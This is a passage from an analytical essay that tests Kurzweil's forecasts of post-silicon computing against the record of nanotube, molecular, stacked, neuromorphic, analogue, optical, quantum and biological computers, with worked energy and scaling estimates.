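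Kurzweil was also sure that experts had come to accept the idea. In his 2002 talk for Edge, he reported a "universal belief" that three-dimensional molecular computing was feasible, and expected computers to use three-dimensional circuits in ten or fifteen years. In 2007 he added that Intel's engineers were confident of it. Many engineers were working on such circuits, but an engineer can be confident that a device will work without expecting it to be cheap by a given year.

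### A million brains in a cubic inch

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil claimed that a cubic inch of nanotube circuits would have a million times the brain's power. By 2005 he had raised this to "up to one hundred million times" for fully developed circuits. By his estimates of the brain's power in each year, this was an increase from 2 × 10²² to 10²⁴ calculations per second.

A cubic inch has room for enough transistors to reach the smaller figure. If each transistor, with its wiring, takes up a cube 100 nanometres on a side (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), a cubic inch holds 1.6 × 10¹⁶ of them. If each switches a billion times a second, and a calculation takes a thousand switchings, the block performs 1.6 × 10²² calculations per second. None of these assumptions is extreme. Kurzweil cites nanotube circuits that ran at 2.5 billion cycles a second in the laboratory, and a theoretical limit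 about 400 times higher.

Heat is a much bigger obstacle than space. At the efficiency ceiling estimated earlier for silicon, the block would draw about 4 megawatts. A cubic inch has 39 square centimetres of surface, so each square centimetre would have to shed about 110 kilowatts, roughly 17 times what the same area of the Sun's surface emits. A perfectly efficient machine that erased one bit per calculation would need only 58 watts. Kurzweil's cubic inch therefore needs almost perfect energy efficiency as well as tiny components, and nanotubes alone do not provide that efficiency.

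### How a nanotube transistor works

A carbon nanotube is a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon rolled into a tube about a nanometre wide. To make a transistor, engineers lay the tube between two metal contacts and put a third electrode, the gate, beside it with a thin insulator in between. A voltage on the gate raises or lowers an energy barrier inside the tube. Current flows between the contacts when the barrier is low and stops when it is high. A silicon transistor works in much the same way, with silicon in place of the tube.

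Electrons pass through a nanotube more easily than through silicon, where they keep colliding with vibrating atoms. In a nanotube they can travel more than a micrometre (a thousand nanometres) between collisions, and their top speed is three to four times that in silicon, according to *Dissertation Machine Learning in Materials Science* (2025). The tube is so thin that the gate controls all of it, which reduces leakage when the transistor is off. A nanotube circuit could therefore run at a lower voltage and use less energy.

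It is hard to make billions of carbon nanotubes alike. A tube's behavior depends on the direction in which its carbon sheet rolls up. When tubes form at random, about a third of them conduct like a metal, and no gate voltage can switch those off. Kurzweil's 2005 book describes an automatic sorting method from Berkeley and Stanford, and an IBM process that destroyed the unwanted tubes on the wafer (the silicon disc on which chips are made). But a large chip needs very high purity. If each of the 208 billion transistors in Nvidia's Blackwell had five tubes, the chip would contain about a trillion. At 99.99 percent purity, 100 million of them would be metallic, and at 99.9999 percent, a million.

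The tubes also have to lie side by side, evenly spaced, with 100 or more in each micrometre. If there are too few, the transistor carries too little current, and where they cross or clump together, the gate loses control of some of them. Attaching metal to the tubes is also awkward. Laboratories often use lift-off, in which they coat the whole wafer with metal, then dissolve a patterned layer underneath to remove the excess. *Manufacturing carbon nanotube transistors using lift-off process* (Gao, Si and Zhang, 2024) examines the imperfections this leaves in transistors and circuits.

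The resistance between a metal contact and a nanotube usually rises as the contact gets shorter, which cancels much of the benefit of a smaller transistor. One remedy is to bond the metal directly to the carbon atoms at the tube's open ends. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a review of nanotube transistors, cites work in which the resistance of such a bond did not depend on its size. Logic also needs two complementary types of transistor, one that carries current as electrons and one that carries it as missing electrons. Silicon makers produce them by adding impurities, but the result is unstable in nanotubes, so researchers often use a different contact metal for each type instead.

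Finished devices can change with age. *Overcoming Ambient Drift and Negative-Bias Temperature Instability in Foundry Carbon Nanotube Transistors* (Srimani, 2024) deals with transistors that drift when exposed to air or held under voltage for a long time. A processor with billions of transistors can tolerate very little drift, since a few that switch at the wrong voltage may spoil its results.

### Nanotube chips so far

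A Stanford group built the first nanotube computer in 2013. It had 178 transistors, worked on one bit at a time and ran at about a thousand cycles a second. In 2019 Gage Hills, Max Shulaker and colleagues at MIT presented RV16X-NANO, a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. It ran ordinary instructions and printed a greeting. The group had found that some combinations of logic gates tolerate metallic tubes much better than others. Designing the chip around those combinations reduced the purity they needed from 99.999999 percent to 99.99 percent.

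In 2024 a team at Peking University reported a chip for the multiplications and additions that neural networks use. It had 3,000 nanotube transistors, worked with 2-bit numbers and drew 295 microwatts. A small neural network based on it recognised handwritten digits with up to 88 percent accuracy. The team estimated from simulations that an 8-bit version, with transistors the size of silicon ones from about 2000, could do a trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's Blackwell does about two trillion per joule with 16-bit numbers, so the nanotube chip would still be less efficient, though its transistors would be much larger.

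I-Connect007's *SkyWater and MIT Begin Second Phase of DARPA-funded 3DSoC Program* describes how MIT and the American chip manufacturer SkyWater brought nanotubes into a commercial factory, making nanotube transistors on 200-millimetre wafers in the same plant that makes silicon ones. In July 2019, according to IEEE Spectrum's *First 3D Nanotube and RRAM ICs Come Out of Foundry*, Shulaker showed a conference audience a wafer with nanotube transistors in one layer and memory cells in another. He called it the first such three-dimensional circuit from a commercial foundry.

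SkyWater and four universities followed it in December 2025 with a more complete chip. It has silicon transistors at the bottom and layers of nanotube transistors and resistive memory above. The memory stores each bit as high or low electrical resistance. Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) reports four times the computing throughput of a comparable chip without the nanotube layers, in the same area and with the same delay. Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* (2025) mentions order-of-magnitude speed gains, a figure that presumably comes from simulations of taller stacks. The team got the fourfold figure by comparing the chip with others made by SkyWater's 90- and 130-nanometre processes, which are two decades behind the best silicon.

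RV16X-NANO has about as many transistors as a silicon processor of the mid-1970s. In the six years leading up to it, the number of transistors in nanotube computers grew about 80-fold, doubling every eleven or twelve months. If that pace had continued, they would reach the 104 billion transistors of a single Blackwell die in about 2041. That would be too late for the human-level AI Kurzweil predicts for 2029, but just early enough for the Singularity he predicts for 2045. However, two chips are a poor basis for a trend, and the Peking chip of 2024 had fewer transistors than MIT's RV16X-NANO.

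### The circuit due in 2008

In his 2007 talk, Kurzweil said a nanotube-based circuit was "due to hit the market next year". He named no product, but he probably meant a memory chip from Nantero, a Massachusetts company whose progress he had praised in the 2005 book.

Nantero's chip was designed only for storage, with each bit held in a tangle of nanotubes between two electrodes. One voltage pulse brings the tubes into contact so that current can pass, and another separates them. The tubes stay in place when the power goes off. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Carbon Nanotube Memory Company's Ship May Finally Come In*, the company deposited the tubes at random to avoid placing each one. A successful launch would have shown that factories could handle nanotubes, but it would not have solved the hardest problem in making nanotube processors.

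In 2002 Nantero promised a product within two years, according to IEEE Spectrum's *With $31.5 Million in New Funds, Nantero Keeps Up the Good Fight*. In eeNews Europe's *CEO interview*, the company's chief executive expected its licensee Fujitsu to start production in 2019. eeNews Analog's *First carbon nanotube NRAM products due in 2020, says Nantero* then reported a further delay. New owners bought the company in August 2021, and their chief executive said in StatNano's *Leading a Carbon Nanotube Innovator Out of the Valley of Death* that his job was to make it profitable. SLAC's December 2023 slides, *Carbon Nanotube Memory Device (NRAM®)*, still class the product as an emerging memory, fifteen years after Kurzweil's launch date.

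### Single molecules and DNA

Kurzweil also hoped for switches made of single molecules, an idea that Avi Aviram and Mark Ratner proposed in the 1970s. His 2005 book describes rotaxanes, molecules in which a ring can move between two positions and so represent a 0 or a 1. In 2007 chemists in California built a rotaxane memory of 160,000 bits, with the bits packed far more densely than in the memory chips of the time. Many of the bits they tested did not work, and the others wore out after a few uses. Researchers still measure currents through single molecules, but nobody has connected large numbers of these molecules into a reliable processor.

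A DNA computer solves a problem with chemical reactions in a test tube. Researchers assign short DNA strands to the parts of a possible answer. The strands join at random into trillions of candidates, and enzymes then destroy those that break the rules of the problem. Kurzweil's example is a 2003 system from the Weizmann Institute in Israel, in which 3 × 10¹⁶ molecular computers together performed 6.6 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second on 50 millionths of a watt. The system used about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per calculation, only 26 times the Landauer limit, but each molecular computer took about 45 seconds per calculation.

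Kurzweil accepts that DNA computers are specialised, because all the molecules have to do the same operation at the same time. They also need a separate strand for every candidate answer, and the number of candidates grows very quickly as problems get larger. The computer scientist Juris Hartmanis calculated that finding a route through 200 cities by the original method would take DNA weighing more than the Earth. Later designs avoid this by using DNA to build circuits instead of searching through every candidate. In 2025 researchers at Caltech reported DNA networks that learn to classify simple patterns. These networks take hours, which might suit a sensor inside a cell but is far too slow to compete with a conventional processor.

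### What chip makers stacked instead

While nanotubes stayed in the laboratory, chip makers began building three-dimensional circuits in silicon. They went furthest with flash memory, which stores files in phones and data centres. Samsung began mass-producing a 24-layer version in 2013, and by 2025 SK hynix was making one with 321 layers. Manufacturers deposit the layers one after another, then etch deep holes through the stack and form a memory cell wherever a hole crosses a layer. Because they etch hundreds of layers together, each extra layer costs relatively little and the price per bit falls.

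AI chips use another kind of stack, called high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers make separate memory chips, thin them, stack them and join them with thousands of vertical wires. Products in 2025 typically had 8 or 12 layers, and HBM4, the standard for the 2026 generation, allows 16. The stack sits beside the processor, so it can deliver data many times faster than ordinary memory. This eases the data bottleneck that Kurzweil's count of calculations leaves out. Stacking does not make memory cheaper, because manufacturers still have to make and test every chip in the stack.

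Processors have so far been stacked only a few layers high. AMD's MI350 AI chips of 2025 place computing chips on top of others that mainly store and route data, and Intel's server processor for 2026, Clearwater Forest, has a similar arrangement. Individual transistors are becoming three-dimensional too. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC brought its 2-nanometre process into volume production in late 2025. Each transistor made with it has several thin sheets of silicon, one above another, with the gate wrapped around them. Chip makers also plan to stack the two complementary types of transistor, but that design was still experimental in 2025.

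Heat explains why memory is stacked so much higher than logic. A chip loses heat through its surface, so ten equally busy layers produce ten times as much heat for the same area to remove. Heat from the layers farthest from the cooler also has to cross all the others. Most cells in a memory chip are idle at any moment, whereas an AI processor keeps much of its circuitry busy. AMD had this problem in 2022, when it bonded extra memory on top of desktop processors. The memory impeded cooling, so AMD had to run these processors more slowly. In late 2024 it moved the memory underneath the processor.

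Engineers can pump liquid through tiny channels between layers, but the channels take up space that wiring needs. They can also run each layer more slowly, as the brain does, but this is practical only if layers are cheap.

### Whether stacked silicon counts

If stacked silicon is the sixth paradigm, then conventional computing has largely fulfilled the prediction, and roughly on time. Kurzweil's 2001 essay supports this reading, since he defines a paradigm there as "a method or approach to solving a problem" and gives shrinking the transistors on a chip as his example. Building upwards is a different method. His candidates for the sixth paradigm included three-dimensional silicon chips, and the ten to fifteen years he gave in 2002 run from 2012 to 2017, when both stacked flash and high-bandwidth memory arrived.

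The 2005 book, however, suggests that Kurzweil didn't think stacked silicon was enough to begin the sixth paradigm. He knew that a company called Matrix Semiconductor was already selling memory chips with several layers of transistors, but he didn't announce that the paradigm had begun. He discussed stacked silicon under the heading "The Bridge to 3-D Molecular Computing", as one of several intermediate steps. By this standard, the sixth paradigm still hadn't arrived in 2026.

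Kurzweil's dates also require a new paradigm to keep prices falling. Stacking did that for flash storage but not for calculation, because two stacked processors cost at least as much to make as two side by side. He was right that chips would become three-dimensional, and the leading AI chips all use stacked memory, but computing per dollar has still improved more slowly than his curve requires.

Silicon and nanotubes may also end up in the same chip. Manufacturers normally heat silicon transistors to around 1,000 °C, which would ruin any circuits already underneath. An MIT thesis, *Lab-to-Fab Monolithic 3D Integrated Carbon Nanotube Transistors*, therefore calls conventional silicon logic incompatible with building one layer directly on another. The SkyWater team added its nanotube layers at no more than 415 °C. If chip makers want many thin layers of logic, they may have to use a new material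 for the upper ones, which would gradually turn conventional stacking into something closer to what Kurzweil described. But some researchers are trying to make silicon transistors at lower temperatures, so the upper layers might not need nanotubes.

The answer matters for Kurzweil's 2045 prediction but not for his 2029 one, because only the later one requires the price of computing to fall a billionfold. A fall that large needs something as radical as molecular circuits.

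### Building with molecules

A cubic inch of Kurzweil's circuitry would contain about 250,000 layers if each were 100 nanometres thick. Printing that many layers of logic one at a time would be far too expensive. Kurzweil expected the circuits to assemble themselves in chemistry flasks instead. More generally, he relied on molecular nanotechnology, which means building objects by controlling where individual molecules go.

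Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed machines called assemblers, which would hold reactive molecules precisely in position so that they bonded as planned, and could build almost any stable structure, including more assemblers. He argued that such machines were possible because the ribosomes in living cells already build complex molecules (proteins) by following instructions.

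Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a spherical form of carbon, objected in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers, because all the neighbouring atoms influence one another during a reaction and would have to be controlled. The fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that enzymes do not need them. In their published exchange of 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out making steel or crystalline silicon, and asked what would replace enzymes in a dry machine.

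Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since he wanted to position molecules, not grip every atom in a reaction. Smalley's later question was harder to answer, because a tool that performs one reaction is far from a set of tools that could build a computer. Kurzweil's 2005 book cites a 2002 experiment in which scientists used the needle of a special microscope to add or remove single silicon atoms. The experiment shows that people can place atoms one at a time, but the method is far too slow to build a processor.

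The physicist Richard Jones accepts that nanoscale machines are possible, since cells are full of them, but thinks Drexler copied the wrong kind of engineering. At that scale, molecules constantly jostle each other and surfaces cling together, so Drexler's rigid gears and rods would bend, shake and stick. Biological machines are soft, and they use the jostling to change shape and move. Jones concludes that Drexler's machines might work in a vacuum at low temperature, but that a warm, wet human body is about the worst place for them. His objection therefore applies less to molecular computers, which engineers could seal and cool, than to nanobots.

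Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, told the United States Congress that the consensus was "that nano-assembly is indeed feasible", but there was no such consensus. Smalley had published his objections two years earlier, and in 2006 a National Research Council review concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing systems might eventually be. Nanotube circuits don't need assemblers, and the chips from MIT and Peking University were made with ordinary chemistry and lithography. But Kurzweil's cubic inch would need either assemblers or self-assembly much more precise than any yet demonstrated.

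The nanobots, one of the technologies Kurzweil needs for the merger of people and machines, must also find their places beside neurons in the brain, exchange signals with them and draw power, all without harming the patient. In 2002 he expected billions of them to be doing this by 2029. By his 2024 book he had moved them to the 2030s, according to a review quoted in the blog post *New Book*. He did not change his date for human-level AI.

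Part of his confidence came from a trend in miniaturisation. He told Congress that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, which would make it 31 times smaller in each dimension after twenty years. Chips have shrunk more slowly. Intel's memory cell of 2003 covered about one square micrometre, and TSMC's of 2023 covers about 0.02, so each side is only about seven times shorter.

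In December 2025 researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented some of the smallest robots ever to carry their own computer. They swim in liquid, take power from light and measure about 200 by 300 micrometres. A capillary is about 8 micrometres wide. If robots like these shrank at the rate Kurzweil gave Congress, they would be narrow enough to enter a capillary in about 2044. At the rate memory cells have actually shrunk, it would take until the late 2050s.

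## Optical, brain-like, quantum and biological computers

Kurzweil's 1999 list of technologies that might succeed the flat chip also included optical and quantum computing, and he allowed for circuits that imitate neurons in his price curve. Researchers now report that such machines cut energy use by a factor of a thousand or more. How much this would help his forecast depends partly on whether the machine does the same computation with less energy or computes in a different way.

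A machine that uses a tenth of the energy for the same computation has the same tenfold advantage on every job it can handle, whatever the job's size. A quantum computer, by contrast, can skip most of the steps an ordinary computer would need for certain problems, and its advantage grows with the size of the problem, but it has no advantage on others. Kurzweil's unit, calculations per second, can describe a machine that uses less energy per calculation but not one that needs fewer calculations.

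Analogue computers, which calculate with quantities such as voltages, can solve exactly the same problems as digital computers once there is even the slightest noise, as Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*. Only an imaginary analogue machine that handled numbers with unlimited precision could solve problems that no digital computer can. Any advantage of real analogue machines must therefore be in speed, energy use or cost.

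### Chips modelled on neurons

Neuromorphic chips copy two features of the brain. They keep memory next to the circuits that use it, so data travels only a short distance, and their artificial neurons send signals only when something changes, so idle parts use little power. Intel's Loihi 2 (2021) does this with ordinary digital silicon, so it is a new design built with the same technology as conventional chips, as the graphics processor was.

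Sandia National Laboratories received Hala Point, Intel's largest neuromorphic machine, in 2024. According to Intel, it has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven, with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion connections, and uses at most 2,600 watts. The machine Sandia had received three years earlier had 50 million neurons, according to Sandia's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*. In July 2026 Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing* still presented Hala Point as the world's largest neuromorphic system. Matching the 10¹⁴ connections that Kurzweil counts in the brain would take about 780 such machines and 2 megawatts.

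Hala Point can process about 380 trillion connections a second. At full power it uses 7 picojoules per connection, while Nvidia's Blackwell needs about 1 picojoule for the multiplication and addition that a connection involves. Hala Point therefore saves energy only when most of its neurons are silent and it can skip their connections.

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, tested the chip on a small language model with 370 million weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Each weight in the model's main layers is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared factor, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. They built one block of the model on a single chip and estimated the whole model's performance from preliminary tests. The table compares the chip with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small low-power computer,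 and its H100 data-centre chip on sequences of 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Hardware and model | Writing: tokens per second | Writing: energy per token | Reading: tokens per second | Reading: energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, adapted model (estimate) | 41.5 | 0.4 J | 6,632 | 3.7 mJ |
| Jetson, conventional model of similar size | 12.8 | 1.2 J | 1,440 | 11.5 mJ |
| H100, same adapted model | 13.5 | 9.8 J | 84,600 | 0.9 mJ |

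Loihi 2 generates text three times as fast as the Jetson using a third of the energy, and on shorter sequences it uses about half the energy. The H100 uses 24 times as much energy as Loihi 2 to generate a token, but it processes a prompt 13 times as fast using a quarter of the energy. It generates text inefficiently here because it is serving one user, whereas in a data centre it would serve many at once and use each weight it fetched many times. The GPUs also ran with 16-bit numbers, and Loihi 2 with 8-bit weights. These results make a fair case for neuromorphic chips in robots and phones, but a much weaker one for data centres.

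*All On-Board* (2026) reports a much larger gain, but on a much smaller task. A Loihi 2 chip learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The cart was simulated on the same chip, and probes measured the energy used. Standard software on an older Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), the V100S, used about a thousand times as much energy and took ten times as long. But balancing a pole involves very little work that a GPU can do in parallel. The paper doesn't include a like-for-like comparison because that would require specially written GPU code, and even that code would probably leave most of the GPU idle.

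Kurzweil's Singularity depends on continuing gains in computing. In *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms*, Aimone (2017), who works at Sandia, asks whether neural computing could keep improving for decades or would bring only a "one-off" gain in efficiency. He is hopeful because neuroscientists keep learning more about the brain, and their discoveries may suggest better algorithms. That would be progress in software as much as in hardware, and he concedes that it has no measure as clear as the number of transistors on a chip.

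Matching the brain's efficiency would also fall far short of what Kurzweil's 2045 computers need. By his estimate of the brain's capacity, a chip as efficient as the brain would use 250 times less energy than the AI chips of 2026, but his 2045 computers would have to use 2.5 billion times less.

### Arithmetic inside the memory

Since fetching a number from memory can take far more energy than multiplying it, some engineers want the memory to do the multiplying. They build a grid of wires with a small device at every crossing. The device's conductance, or how easily it lets current through, stores one weight. If Gᵢⱼ is the weight where row i crosses column j, and Vᵢ is the voltage on row i, the current that comes out of column j is

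Iⱼ = Σᵢ Gᵢⱼ·Vᵢ

Each device multiplies the voltage across it by its conductance to produce a current, and the currents in each column add together in a shared wire. Applying one set of voltages therefore multiplies a whole table of weights by a list of inputs without moving the weights. This operation makes up most of the computation in neural networks. If amplifiers feed the outputs back into the grid, the same circuit can solve a system of equations by settling to the solution.

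Kurzweil had this general approach in mind in 2001 when he assumed that neural calculations would cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones. The obstacles are now well known, and Ulmann and colleagues describe them frankly, even though some of the team work for a company that sells analogue computers. No two devices are quite alike, their conductances drift, and rewriting a device takes energy and wears it out. Engineers therefore cannot train a network once and copy its weights to a million chips, as they can with digital chips. They have to adjust the network for each chip, and sometimes again later.

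Because the rest of the computer is digital, analogue circuits need converters to turn numbers into voltages and currents back into numbers. These converters can use more energy and space than the analogue arithmetic itself. The resources an analogue circuit needs can also grow exponentially with the number of bits of precision. Analogue circuits are therefore better suited to neural networks that work with 4-bit numbers, but low precision reduces the resources digital chips need as well.

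### The claims for attention

The boldest claim for analogue hardware concerns attention, the part of a language model that relates each new token to earlier ones. For each token, the model computes and stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When a new token arrives, the model compares a third list, that token's query, with all the stored keys to work out how much each earlier token matters, then adds up the stored values, weighted accordingly. A graphics processor has to fetch all the stored keys and values again for each token the model generates.

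Most in-memory designs are poorly suited to attention. *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)*, a review of one common type of device, notes that an ordinary network's weights need writing once, after which the grid only reads them. Attention, however, adds new keys and values at every step, and resistive devices are slow to write and wear out with repeated writing.

In *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025) avoid this by storing each number as charge on a tiny capacitor, which a circuit can rewrite in ten nanoseconds. Voltage pulses of varying length carry the query into a grid that holds the keys. The output passes as further pulses into a second grid, which holds the values, without being converted to digital form. In the abstract, they claim gains of up to two orders of magnitude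 in speed and four in energy. Their detailed comparison with an H100 shows the design running 100 times faster and using 70,000 times less energy.

Nobody has built this chip. In the preprint *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024) simulated its analogue circuits with standard design software, assuming a 28-nanometre silicon process. They compared the results with measurements from two real graphics processors, the RTX 4090 and the Jetson Nano, as each generated 1,024 tokens. The energy figures assume silicon transistors, but the compact layout assumes an experimental type made from metal oxides, which would take up about a nineteenth of the space.

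The comparison also makes the graphics processor look less efficient than it would be on a larger task. The simulated circuit uses 6.1 nanojoules per token for each attention head (a unit that does one set of comparisons), or 73 nanojoules for the twelve heads in a layer. If the H100 uses 70,000 times as much, it uses about 5 millijoules. At the 5 picojoules per bit given earlier for main memory, reading the task's 1.6 million stored numbers in 16-bit form should take about 0.13 millijoules, and the arithmetic adds little to that. Roughly a factor of 40 in the claimed advantage therefore seems to come from running a small task on a very large chip. Compared with a well-used digital chip, the analogue design would still save a remarkable amount of energy, using about 1,700 times less, or about 430 times less if the digital chip stored its numbers in 4 bits (the analogue cells hold 3).

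The silicon capacitors also leak, losing most of their charge in 5 milliseconds. The simulation accounts for this, but it assumes that attention takes up all the model's time, so a new token arrives every 780 nanoseconds. At 100 tokens a second, tokens would be 10 milliseconds apart, and the cells would lose 86 percent of their signal between one token and the next. Metal-oxide cells, a less mature technology, can hold their charge for seconds, which might solve the problem.

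Leroux and colleagues adapted GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, to the imperfections of the simulated circuits. The adapted model averaged 41.8 percent on a set of language tests, compared with 43.0 percent for the public version and 41.5 percent for a digital version they trained themselves. An adapted version with 1.5 billion weights scored 51.7 percent, compared with 55.1 percent for its public counterpart, a gap they attribute mainly to differences in training. These results suggest that imprecise analogue attention can work in language models, at least in ones far smaller than those of 2026.

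The saving reported for hardware that has been built is smaller. *Perovskite neuromorphic engine for transformer architectures* reports that an analogue attention module, as part of a network for tracking objects and answering questions about pictures, uses 1.7 percent of the energy of a GPU workstation. This 58-fold saving is about a thousandth of the one claimed from simulation, although the tasks and baselines differ.

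### When only part of the work gets faster

A large gain on attention does not mean a large gain for the whole model. Amdahl's law, an old rule of computer design, gives the overall speed-up S when a fraction f of the work runs p times faster:

S = 1/((1 − f) + f/p)

If 80 percent of an AI workload moves to hardware that is 100 times faster, the whole job runs only 4.8 times faster. The part that moved now takes 0.8 percent of the original total time, but the other 20 percent takes as long as before, for a total of 20.8 percent. Even if the new hardware were infinitely fast, the job would run only five times faster, a limit that Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) also calculate in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*.

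The same formula applies to energy. With a full window of 1,024 tokens, attention in GPT-2 takes about 19 million multiplications per token, or 13 percent of the arithmetic. The rest of the model takes about 124 million, one for each weight. If energy use is proportional to the arithmetic, hardware that cut attention's energy use by a factor of thousands would still reduce the total by no more than 13 percent.

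The analogue design helps more with longer texts, because the work of attention grows with the window and the work of the rest of the model does not. With a window of 8,192 tokens, attention would be 55 percent of the work in a model of this size, and eliminating that work would reduce the total by a factor of 2.2. Designers could also move the rest of the model onto analogue grids, as Leroux and colleagues suggest. They would have to move practically everything to achieve a 2.5-billionfold saving, because if even a millionth of the original energy use stayed on conventional hardware, the overall saving could not exceed a millionfold.

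### Computing with light

Light can do the same multiplication. A partly transparent element multiplies the strength of a beam by the fraction of light it lets through. A detector that collects several beams adds their strengths. The signals cross the device at close to the speed of light, and beams of different colours can share a path without disturbing one another.

That last property is also a weakness, because a neural network needs steps in which one signal changes how the circuit treats another, and light beams normally pass through each other unaffected. Most designs therefore turn the light into electrical signals between steps, which requires the same kind of converters that burden analogue chips. The lasers also use power. Optical parts are bulky too. The infrared light used in communications has a wavelength of about 1,500 nanometres, and the components that steer it cannot be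 much smaller than that, so a chip holds far fewer of them than transistors.

Light may be more useful for carrying data than for calculating. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014), a survey by a chip-design researcher, lists optical channels, ultimately limited by the speed of light, as a possible alternative to the metal wires on a chip. Moving data uses so much of a modern chip's energy that better connections could matter more than arithmetic that uses less energy. But optical connections between silicon processors would keep conventional computing in use for longer instead of replacing it.

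### What quantum computers speed up

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, physical systems such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits that can be in a blend of 0 and 1. A full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, one for every string of n zeros and ones, and a single operation can change them all. Fifty qubits have about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, and each additional qubit doubles the number.

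This doubling partly explains why people so often name quantum computing as the route to the Singularity. If every amplitude counted as a calculation, 117 qubits would pass the 10³⁵ that Kurzweil requires for 2045, and adding one qubit a year would keep pace with his yearly doubling indefinitely. Quantum computers also seem the natural next step to people who think silicon chips have reached their limit. In *A path to AI*, Dronic (2017) argues that a major breakthrough in AI needs one in hardware, expects transistors to stop shrinking by 2021, and suggests quantum computers as the answer. Quiggin's 2005 review also described Kurzweil as relying on quantum effects to replace existing chips. Some people are also drawn to quantum computers because they believe the mind itself works by quantum effects.

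But nobody can read the amplitudes. Measuring n qubits produces one random string of n bits and destroys the rest of the information. The probability of getting a given string is the square of its amplitude's size. Those 117 qubits would yield 117 bits, about enough to store fifteen letters.

To get a useful answer, a programmer has to arrange the operations so that the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, as waves do when a crest meets a trough, and those of right answers reinforce each other. This works only for problems with a structure suited to interference, such as factoring large numbers. Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for the length of a repeating pattern, and interference picks out that length. The algorithm is exponentially faster than the best ordinary methods known, and most experts believe that no ordinary method can match it, though nobody has proved this.

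Many everyday tasks offer no comparable shortcut. Markov gives the example of sorting a list, which quantum computers do no faster than conventional ones, and concludes that quantum computers hold promise only in niche applications. Running a language model also looks like a poor fit, because the computer has to load billions of separate weights, and loading them one after another takes as many steps on a quantum computer as on any other.

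Ulmann and colleagues expect quantum computers to matter most in chemistry and materials science. Molecules follow quantum rules, so an ordinary computer needs exponentially many numbers to simulate them exactly, while a quantum computer can imitate them directly. Such simulations might indirectly help Kurzweil's forecasts if they led chemists to better materials for molecular circuits, but quantum computing would not itself lower the price of the 10²⁶ or 10³⁵ calculations per second in those forecasts.

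Noise is the main practical obstacle to quantum computing. Heat and stray signals disturb qubits, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit and keep correcting its errors. In 2026 Ulmann and colleagues still called the present machines noisy and treated a fully error-tolerant one as hypothetical. Earlier forecasts give little reason to trust predicted dates. An official roadmap of 2004 predicted 50 physical qubits by 2012, and in 2014 Markov used it as an example of forecasters assuming solutions that nobody had yet developed and tested.

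### Living cells as computers

Cells do arithmetic with chemicals. If two genes produce the same protein, its concentration reflects the sum of what each would produce alone. Two kinds of molecule bind at a rate proportional to the product of their concentrations, because they have to meet first. Biologists have used such reactions to build circuits inside cells that classify signals, count events and store memories. In one experiment that Ulmann and colleagues describe, light changed the electrical state of part of a bacterial colony, and the lit region remained distinguishable for more than three hours.

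Living neurons are the most obvious candidates for a brain-like computer. Researchers can grow them in a dish or as organoids, which are small clumps of tissue that resemble parts of an organ, and exchange signals with them through electrodes. In one approach, called reservoir computing, researchers feed signals into the tissue without programming it, record its complicated response, and train a conventional program to read the answer from that response. The method also works without living tissue, and engineers have used it to recognise handwritten digits with a network of very simple electronic circuits, each built around a single transistor.

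For now, living computers look most useful for biological tasks. Ulmann and colleagues suggest sensors, the control of medical treatments and the clean-up of pollution, because the cells can work in the environment they are measuring. They also warn that a cell's ability to adapt makes it difficult to engineer, even though that ability is part of its appeal. A computer that changes on its own is hard to test and impossible to copy exactly.

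Kurzweil's threshold for 2045 is a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Neurons could not reach it, because at 20 watts per brain, that much tissue would need 200 million terawatts, more than a thousand times the sunlight that strikes the Earth. This power estimate does not depend on how many calculations a brain performs, because the threshold is itself a multiple of brain capacity.

### Silicon's head start

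A new kind of computer has to compete with an industry that has been improving its product for sixty years. Markov attributes the success of general-purpose digital chips to economies of scale and to the software people have written for them. A chip that can run any program has an enormous market, and its sales pay for factories that no specialised product could support. Digital chips also give the same answer every time, so manufacturers can test them thoroughly and programmers can rely on them.

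Developers of rival technologies also tend to underestimate how much silicon will improve while they work. Markov recalls that around 2004 researchers used live viruses to pattern tiny materials. Viruses are more than 20 nanometres across, which then seemed very small. Ten years later manufacturers were making 14-nanometre chips with light, so the viruses no longer offered an advantage.

Etiemble thinks a new technology needs at least a tenfold advantage. At the pace Epoch AI finds for AI chips, that advantage disappears in about six years unless the new technology improves too. Loihi 2 was already five years old in 2026. A hundredfold advantage would last less than twelve years, and a technology can easily take that long to get from the laboratory to a factory.

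Software causes further delay. Abreu and colleagues had to choose an unusual language model, write low-level code for each type of artificial neuron, and find substitutes for two mathematical functions that Loihi 2 could not calculate directly. They could not run the same model even on Nvidia's Jetson, because the Jetson did not support a software tool the model depended on. A company with a fast new kind of computer and few programmers would find such problems much harder to solve.

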